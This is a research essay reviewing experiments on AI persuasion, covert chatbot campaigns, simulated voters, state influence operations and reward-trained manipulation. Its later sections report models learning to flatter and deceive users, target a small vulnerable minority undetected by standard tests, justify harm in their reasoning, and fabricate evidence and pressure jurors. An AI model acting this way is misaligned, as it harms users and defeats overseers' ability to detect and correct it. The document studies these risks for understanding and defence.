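Until recently, language models and people seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. Results varied widely across the studies, which used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

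Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. Participants discussed a UK policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

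| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own past conversations. It narrowed the gap, but none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

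The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

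Understanding the listener didn't help the human persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

Whether participants thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. A manipulator who wants to change opinions on policy may therefore gain more from making many plausible claims than from having personal information about the reader.

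Most of the effect had faded 5 to 10 months later. Among participants who replied to a follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Getting people to act

A campaign usually wants votes, money or signatures, and changing someone's opinion may not produce any of them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A participant counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

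Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But versions of the system that changed opinions more did not consistently collect more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

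Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures rose mostly among those who already did. This suggests that opinion data can be useful even without tailoring messages, because a campaign that knows who already agrees with it can focus on getting those people to act.

Donations can follow the same pattern as signatures. In the experiment with expert persuaders, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Claude was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. It raised donations by 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

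### Telling a model to manipulate

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people, either by whatever means it chose or by supplying information. Akbulut and colleagues also told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and a list of manipulative techniques to use, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. They gave another version the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

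In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Yet the two versions changed people's views about equally, and both did better than the cards. Explicit manipulation worked better on some measures for other topics, where it strengthened more participants' existing preferences about investments and reversed more preferences about supplements.

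Participants changed their beliefs less when a model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it cast doubt on their surroundings or turned them against other groups. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. Someone planning to manipulate a population would therefore learn little from a trial in another country. Survey data might show that people in the target country hold different opinions, but the manipulator would still need a local trial to find out which techniques work there.

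### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiments so far paid people to talk about a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its operator has a hidden aim. They built a general assistant with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another AI could bring a file of their preferences and past instructions.

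After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do this only briefly, once per conversation, when there was a natural opening. The others kept the normal assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

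Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically fall from the average. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

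The main obstacle was that the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, which nearly doubled that share, but 40% never encountered the subject. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally alongside jobs and money. Other subjects would have been harder to raise, since only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

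Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference between the two methods. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people who heard the argument because of the instruction:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some also came weeks before the final survey. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to help, since people whose earlier chats had more openings for it heard it more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

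An earlier trial on the same platform supports the view that a hidden instruction can still change users' opinions when the topic gets proper attention. The researchers paid users to discuss social media and gave some of them an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Those users' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained after three weeks.

Users also noticed the covert campaign to some extent. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. A company could have the assistant argue more often or at greater length, but this would make the campaign easier to notice.

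Basic income was probably an easy subject for persuasion, because many Americans haven't formed firm views about it. But other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect: the assistant followed a restrained instruction and had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a widely used assistant produced it among enough voters.

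### What these experiments leave open

A system with a long memory of its user might be more persuasive than one with a short profile, but the evidence is limited. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with some participants, used a profile written from a survey of personality, life events and circumstances for others, and had no personal information about the rest.

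People in both personalised groups felt that the chatbot knew them better, but they didn't feel closer to it than the others did. After the first day they were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice, though the survey group later largely caught up. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on that first day, so the instructions to personalise may themselves have put people off. Users revealed personal details to it at a faster-growing rate, which would give such a system more to work with over time. Five days of relationship advice is very different from a year of conversations with an assistant designed to sell something or change a vote.

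These studies gave models people's political views, demographic details and personality scores, but not the most worrying kinds of personal information, such as debts, affairs or a recent bereavement. Researchers can't ethically exploit such facts to harm participants, and Akbulut and colleagues leave tests of highly personalised techniques on vulnerable people to future work. The small average gain from knowing someone's party is weak evidence of what a fraudster could do with knowledge of their gambling. An average gain of 0.43 points is also compatible with large effects on a few people. Whether a system might learn to single out vulnerable users without instructions is a separate question.

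It is also unclear how much personal information helps when the aim is to get people to act. The 0.43-point gain was in agreement, and in the petition experiments, what changed people's opinions didn't predict what got them to sign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say the comparison of personalised with generic messages is among those that researchers need to repeat using real behaviour.

Models have also improved since the main test of personalisation, which ended in May 2025 and had GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 among its strongest systems. The later comparison with expert humans ended in May 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2. A current model can sometimes recognise a prolific writer from one unsigned text, so it might start a conversation with information about much of what that person has published. It could also be better at choosing arguments to suit a given reader, a step that added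 little to earlier models' persuasiveness. To test this, a new experiment could give the same strong model a full profile of each person in half its sample and no information about the rest, then measure what both groups believe and do some months later.

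## Could a system use opinion data to anticipate opposition and plan a campaign?

Survey data could help a system predict which groups will object to a plan and what worries they will raise. It is much less useful for predicting who will organise against the plan or what would change their minds. A planner could test messages on a language model first, but models' ratings of which arguments are convincing often differ from people's. The best-documented influence operations drew on news stories, public posts and files on named people, and there is little evidence of how much these sources helped.

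### What a planner needs to know

The AI developer from the earlier example, which wants to defeat a law restricting AI in hiring, could ask a model to plan its campaign. The table lists the information the model would need and how much of it a survey supplies.

| The planner needs to know | Published totals | Microdata |
|---|---|---|
| Who objects | Shares of broad groups, such as adults under 30 | Which combinations of traits go with objecting |
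| How strongly | Only if a question asked about it | Which respondents gave strong answers to several questions |
| For what reasons | How common each listed worry is | Which worries go with opposition to the law |
| Who will act on it | At most, how many people say they would | What sort of people say they would |
| Which message would change that | Nothing | Nothing, unless the survey included an experiment |

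In Pew's survey from June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 71% expected it to lead to fewer jobs. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of adults held both views, and at most 52% did. If the overlap is 23%, over half of the concerned people don't expect job losses, and a campaign that promised new jobs wouldn't address their concerns. If it is 52%, every concerned person expects job losses. A planner with microdata, which records each respondent's answers, could calculate the actual overlap and see how it varies with age or party.

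Even then, a worry that correlates with opposition may not cause it. Someone who opposes AI because they distrust technology companies may agree with every complaint about AI on the list, and still oppose AI after a campaign has answered one of them.

Microdata also includes few people from small groups. A group that makes up 1% of Pew's 3,488 respondents contains about 35 people, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Generating extra respondents with a language model to fill the gap is risky. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) cites another result from Bisbee's comparison of ChatGPT with a US election survey, in which 48% of the relationships estimated from synthetic answers differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of the relationships that differed were in the opposite direction. A planner relying on such data could conclude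 that a worry makes people support the law when it makes them oppose it.

GovAI drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and found that the vast majority measured what people think about AI, rather than how they feel or what they do. Opinions and actions can differ. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not reliably collect the most signatures. GovAI also found that support for AI varies widely with its use, so general concern about AI is a poor predictor of who would campaign over hiring software.

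Survey microdata describes the kind of person who objects, but it doesn't name anyone. To contact or monitor likely opponents, the planner also needs a file of names, such as a voter register. A company that runs a popular chatbot could do without that file for its own users, since it can infer their traits during a conversation and reply to them there.

### What a good prediction is worth

To fill in the last row of the table, a planner could have a model predict how far each of several messages would shift support, and then send the message with the highest prediction. How much this helps depends on the correlation, *r*, between the predicted and true effects. If the two are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, then:

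average gain over a random choice = *r* × spread of true effects × expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws

The spread is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and *k* is the number of messages. The last term is how many standard deviations the highest of *k* predictions usually is above their average, about 1.54 for ten messages. Multiplying by *r* allows for the part of the top prediction's lead that comes from error.

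The next table is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes that the true effects have a spread of 1 percentage point.

| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Gain with 10 messages | Gain with 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |

A language model can write a hundred messages almost as easily as ten, but with a weak predictor, one with a correlation of 0.2, the extra ninety add only 0.2 points. Raising the correlation to 0.8 adds 0.9 points with the same ten messages. To gain 1.2 points with the weak predictor, the planner would have to choose among more than a billion messages.

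Digital twins exaggerate the effects of what people read, often several times over. This doesn't reduce the gain if they exaggerate every effect by the same factor, because multiplying every prediction by eight, for example, leaves the order of the messages and the value of *r* unchanged. The gain is smaller when the predictions put the messages in the wrong order.

### How well models recognise a convincing argument

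To measure *r* directly, researchers would need to have a model predict the average effects of many messages and then test all of those messages on people. Several studies have measured something close to *r*.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. The researchers showed each model one reply at a time and asked it to play the poster and decide whether the reply had changed their view.

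The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Both people and models favoured long replies with links to evidence. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

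These scores are not values of *r*. Each one concerns a single reader's yes or no, which depends partly on that reader's quirks. Such quirks average out over a large audience, so a model might predict a message's average effect better than it predicts one person's reaction. Two earlier results give mixed evidence on this. Park and colleagues' twins mostly got the relative sizes of five experiments' effects right, but those experiments differed from each other far more than ten versions of one leaflet would. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites 2024 work in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgements.

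Training on persuasion outcomes can produce a better predictor. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made open models more persuasive, so its predictions must have been useful. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) describes a simpler predictor. Researchers had language models rate ChangeMyView arguments on qualities such as how interesting they were, then trained a conventional classifier on the ratings to predict which arguments would succeed.

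Opinion data might still improve such a predictor by describing the audience. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which scores text on 15 dimensions of rhetoric, concludes that the effect of engaging language probably depends on the audience's existing attitudes, the medium and the context. A predictor given only the message could not account for these factors.

### Simulated focus groups

A focus group is a discussion, typically among six to ten people, that a researcher organises to hear how they react to a topic. Political parties use focus groups to learn why voters hold their views and test wording. In a simulated focus group, several copies of a model each play a different voter and talk to one another or to a moderator.

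Campaigners took an interest in this early on. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) includes one campaigner's account of experiments with simulated swing voters and Trump supporters. The campaigner found their replies indistinguishable from those of real people, but a believable reply can still be wrong about what voters think. Porter sees this as the main danger, because a campaign is more likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds plausible.

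In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) say that whether a party can justify using a simulated group depends first on what the group is for. They rule out simulation, however low the stakes, if the party wants to discover how people make sense of an issue, which emerges as participants argue, adopt each other's phrases or fall silent. They think simulation can help to shorten the list if the party has already drawn up options, such as three slogans, and wants to compare them.

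For comparing options, they ask for better evidence as mistakes become more costly:

- To generate ideas for an internal meeting, a party can use voters that a model has simply made up.
- For limited and reversible choices, such as how to divide resources, it should base the simulated voters on real data and preferably check the results with some people.
- For paid advertising or targeting, a simulation can suggest what to test next, but the party should test the message on real people before using it.

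In their hypothetical example, a party tests three messages for swing voters on simulated voters based on demographics and past survey answers. The simulated voters respond most to message A but doubt its credibility, and they show little interest in message C. The party then holds three live focus groups before deciding which messages to invest in.

Opinion data is clearly useful in this scheme because it gives the made-up voters some basis in fact. But the scheme rests on a review of earlier research, and the example doesn't test whether a party that follows the scheme wins more votes. Other recent work also supports limited uses. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recommends synthetic respondents for trying out question wording and comparing broad groups, but warns that success at these tasks does not validate copies of individuals. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional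 Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) used synthetic participants to rerun published experiments in which people choose between options that differ in several features. They concluded that the validity of such participants depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

Simulated groups are limited as a tool for anticipating opposition. In an experiment that Novelli and colleagues cite, simulated participants kept repeating opinions and soon stopped making new points. In another, models playing opposing political camps drifted back towards their usual manner instead of arguing like partisans. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly, and that outliers can shift other people's opinions. A planner could therefore get a good list of familiar objections but miss the unusual person who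 starts a movement.

A party can also misuse a simulation that works fairly well. The simulation costs so little to run that a faction could repeat it until it gets the result it wants, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". They also expect that campaign staff who stop listening to real voters will get worse at interpreting them.

### Training persuaders on simulated listeners

A developer could go further and train a model to persuade simulated people. A second model plays the listener, and training rewards responses that change the listener's stated opinion. The persuader can train on millions of these conversations without paying human participants, which would remove one of the main costs of collecting data on persuasion.

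Cheng and You trained small models in this way. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters became about as good as much larger models at persuading a simulated listener, and the improvement held when other models played the listener. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the listener's changes of mind in 149 transcripts were reasonable, and the model never tried to persuade them.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built more stubborn listeners. Each one has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. Repeating an argument too often makes it immune to that approach. Training works as follows:

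1. The persuader sends a message and the listener replies.
2. In a separate copy of the conversation, the software asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is now more open to the proposal.
3. The software scores each answer as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and averages the three scores.
4. The persuader earns a reward for any rise in the average since the previous turn, and a further reward at the end that depends mainly on whether the listener accepts.

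The reward for each turn is half the change in the average score, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.3. The persuader can therefore learn which message helped, even if the conversation ends in refusal.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,800 scenarios and tested it on 120 others, in areas such as healthcare and financial advice. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of the test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards. Among the models without this training, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the best reached 25.8%. The trained persuader also did well against listener models that were not used in its training.

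*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated listeners change their minds as people do. The researchers first had GPT-5 argue with people who rated their belief in a claim after every message. In one analysis, about half of the people hardly changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then gradually went part of the way back.

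The researchers then tested simulated listeners against a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". An ordinary language model playing the listener changed its mind more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation, the listener started out 3% convinced that governments should not have the right to censor the internet. It was still at 3% after GPT-5's arguments, but rose to 92% after repetition. Overall, repetition came second among six persuaders, ahead of several leading models. When the listener's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected, repetition came first.

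Ordinary simulated listeners could also be much easier to move in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, GPT-5 raised one listener's support from 1% to 93%, but couldn't lower another's from 99%. A planner using such listeners might conclude that real opponents of the policy are easy to persuade and that real supporters won't change their minds, even though both results came from the model.

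Moore and colleagues built an alternative that stores the listener's beliefs as explicit probabilities and updates them by fixed rules. Repetition ranked last against this listener. A language model that judged the transcripts scored the listener's human-likeness at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners. But its final beliefs were only slightly closer than the ordinary listeners' to those of people who had started from similar positions. The researchers treat that comparison as a pilot. All the human participants talked to GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to bare repetition.

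A persuader trained on a listener that gives in to repetition would learn to repeat itself. Testing it on other models might not reveal the problem, because Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people about which arguments work. The transfer results in both training studies are therefore weak evidence about human audiences. Moore and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether persuaders that succeed in simulation also succeed with people.

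### What influence operations have used

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a covert campaign to influence public attitudes to AI. It reports that people probably based in China used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and posted on X with links to genuine news stories. In one request, they asked for comic strips about a power grid's auction prices, based on a regional newspaper report.

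The operators could find a suitable grievance by reading the local news. They had also studied how Facebook's groups, advertising tools and recommendations might help them reach people, and planned to test different topics and audiences. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in the debate over data centres, but its conclusion that the campaign failed doesn't make the foreign threat look larger.

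In October 2026 OpenAI reported two more influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research centre and forged leaked documents, and an Iranian one that invented seven journalists. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, but their social media comments attracted little attention. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

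Neither account mentions what data the operators had about their audiences. Both operations reached people mainly by getting material into trusted places. In the Russian campaign's most successful case, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to it. The operators needed to know about a historical quarrel that is described in any encyclopedia. In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, an OpenAI investigator had already said of earlier operations that AI helps to produce content but does not solve the main problem of distributing it credibly.

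Some operators collect data about people. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that China-linked users asked ChatGPT for code to gather profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. Fraudsters have used a few simple traits to choose targets and start conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf.

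GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, planned something much closer to the campaign in the first table. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, publishes 399 pages of leaked files from the company. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes a method of collecting millions of social media posts, building psychological profiles from them, and using AI to run fake personas designed to appeal to particular people.

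The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) gives more detail about GoLaxy, based on an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. GoLaxy planned to identify opponents by collecting at least 50,000 news articles and sorting the people in them into four categories (hardliners, friendly, swing and objective), with at least 1,000 key people in each. It claimed to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong to about 3,000 key actors and over 100 opinion leaders. It also held about 23 million household registration records from Taiwan and planned to simulate the preferences and language of its target audiences.

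Most of this is information about named people, taken from news, posts and official records. It is useful to a planner who wants to find and isolate opponents and may not need to persuade them. An anonymous survey would have added little to it.

The files are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results. Some are sales material, in which a company has reason to exaggerate. According to the files, creating convincing fake accounts in large numbers remained difficult, and Doublethink Lab confidently linked only four accounts to the company. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but GoLaxy denied the allegations to the *New York Times*. News reports also conflict on whom its American files cover. The Record counts at least 117 Republican members of Congress, while The Online Citizen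 reports all members of the 117th Congress.

None of these accounts gives a measured effect on opinions or votes. In a conversation hosted by Lawfare, the researchers who published the files discussed how hard it is to measure the effectiveness of such operations. View and reply counts show only how many people a campaign reached. Measuring persuasion would require a comparison with similar people who never saw the messages, and a covert operator has no reason to publish one.

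## Would a system manipulate people without being told to?

Training can make a model prone to manipulating people even if nobody asked for that. In experiments where researchers rewarded models for winning users' approval or changing a listener's belief, the models learned to flatter, lie and invent evidence. Most of these experiments used small models and simulated people, so they show how such a tendency could arise but not how common it is in the chatbots people use. In one well-known real case, a chatbot pushed a political message after somebody had changed its instructions.

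### Ability and inclination

A model is able to manipulate if it can write a manipulative message when a task calls for one, and inclined to manipulate if it writes one when its instructions don't ask for it. Being good at predicting people gives a model only the ability. A base model can continue a fraudster's letter or the victim's statement to the police equally well, because pretraining text contains both. Pretraining doesn't reward the model for what its readers later believe or do.

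Most persuasion experiments measure ability, because the researchers tell the model to persuade. A test of inclination has to leave that instruction out. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to such a test when they told one version of Gemini 3 Pro not to deceive people. It still used some manipulative techniques, but they had also given it a hidden goal.

Post-training often inclines a model against manipulating people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model to make texts more persuasive. It refused, even though somebody had already altered it to refuse less, and complied only after they trained it on text from conspiracy websites. Anyone able to retrain the model could therefore remove its refusals.

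### How rewards could create an inclination

The score used in reinforcement learning could be a user's thumbs-up, the time a user keeps chatting, or the change in a listener's belief. All of these depend on how a person reacts, so a reply that gets the desired reaction unfairly scores as high as one that gets it fairly. Training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model can learn to manipulate people without planning anything.

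Companies have reasons to use such scores. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users' ratings cost a company nothing, and that higher satisfaction or engagement is good for business.

An invented example shows why this can lead a model to treat users differently. Suppose 2% of users like flattery even when it harms them. The table gives each reply's chance of getting a thumbs-up.

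| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 80% | 20% |
| Easily flattered users (2%) | 30% | 90% |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up 79.0% of the time, and one that flatters everyone gets one 21.4% of the time. The best result, 80.2%, comes from flattering only the 2% of users who prefer it. Overall, that is just 1.2 points better than honesty, a gain a company might not notice. But in conversations with those users the gain is 60 points, so training strongly favours flattering them if something in the text reveals who they are.

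### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues found this pattern in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, and had language models play its users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged people who said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. If a booking failed without the user seeing it, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When someone was unsure whether to try smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and it agreed with political views however extreme they were.

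The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

The chatbot told gameable users from the others by the background description that came with each conversation. Another model had written these descriptions, with instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. The chatbot learned from the ratings, without being told, which group would reward which reply. The result held even when the descriptions didn't present the gameable users as gullible, so any cue that reliably goes with the ratings might be enough. Chatbots already infer users' traits from what they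 write, so a chatbot in real use would have such cues without needing a survey.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users and the original model. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot went from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to subtly discouraging users from booking.

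In some tests, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it planned to deceive them for their own benefit. Someone checking this reasoning for signs of ill will could easily miss the problem.

### What the simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues chose which users would reward harmful replies, so their experiment can't show how many real users would. They argue that a small minority plausibly would, and that this is enough for a system to learn to manipulate them. But the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas a real user who followed bad advice might regret it the next day and rate the chatbot poorly or stop using it. Real users also give mixed and changing signs of who they are. The results did hold for other small models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters.

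Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions.

Later research confirms that user ratings can change more than a chatbot's tone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could make a model repeat false claims to everyone else. They also cite a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a risk of learning from user feedback. These results make it more plausible that ratings could shape a deployed chatbot in ways its developer didn't intend, but they don't show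 that any deployed chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users.

### Rewarding only a change of belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested what happens when a model's reward depends on how far it shifts a listener's belief. They used records of trials at London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror, who gave a probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it made up.

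Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

reward = juror's final probability of convicting − juror's starting probability

Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised jurors who started at 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised them to 96%. Its made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and it put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Nobody had told it to make up claims or pressure the juror. After training, it also made up more claims when it played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles it had not trained on.

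The researchers analysed 8,800 conversations, allowing for how strong each case was. The tactics most closely associated with large changes in belief included invented evidence, misrepresentation and pressure, but also some fair tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was fair, so training could favour whichever tactics the model found most easily.

Some of the made-up claims may not have been deliberate lies, because training apparently made the model worse at judging the evidence as well as less honest. The researchers took unsupported statements from the cases and asked the prosecutor model whether they were true. One such statement, from the trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man in Hammersmith in 1804 during a ghost scare, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. As training went on, the model got worse at recognising the same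 set of fabrications. It also did worse when the researchers asked in the middle of the trial than when they asked separately.

They then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial, meaning those that distort the facts or put improper pressure on the juror.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining fair and unfair tactics in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% | Before training for persuasion |
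| The same, plus honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% | 16.4% | Before training for persuasion |
| Definitions and a penalty for each unfair tactic | 56.7% | 55.3% | After 200 training steps |
| Definitions, honest examples and the penalty | 72.1% | 60.5% | After 200 training steps |
| Training the model to spot fabrications | Almost none | Almost none | After 100 training steps |

The benefit of definitions and examples faded once the model was rewarded only for changing beliefs. The model identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and used them anyway. The penalty worked better because it changed the reward itself, subtracting 0.3 for each kind of unfair tactic. A prosecutor that raised the juror from 10% to 90% with three kinds of unfair tactic would score 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, while one that reached only 50% by fair means would score 0.4. The penalty reduced pressure more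 than distortion of the facts. It also made models less persuasive than those trained without it, so a company that cares only about results has a reason to leave it out.

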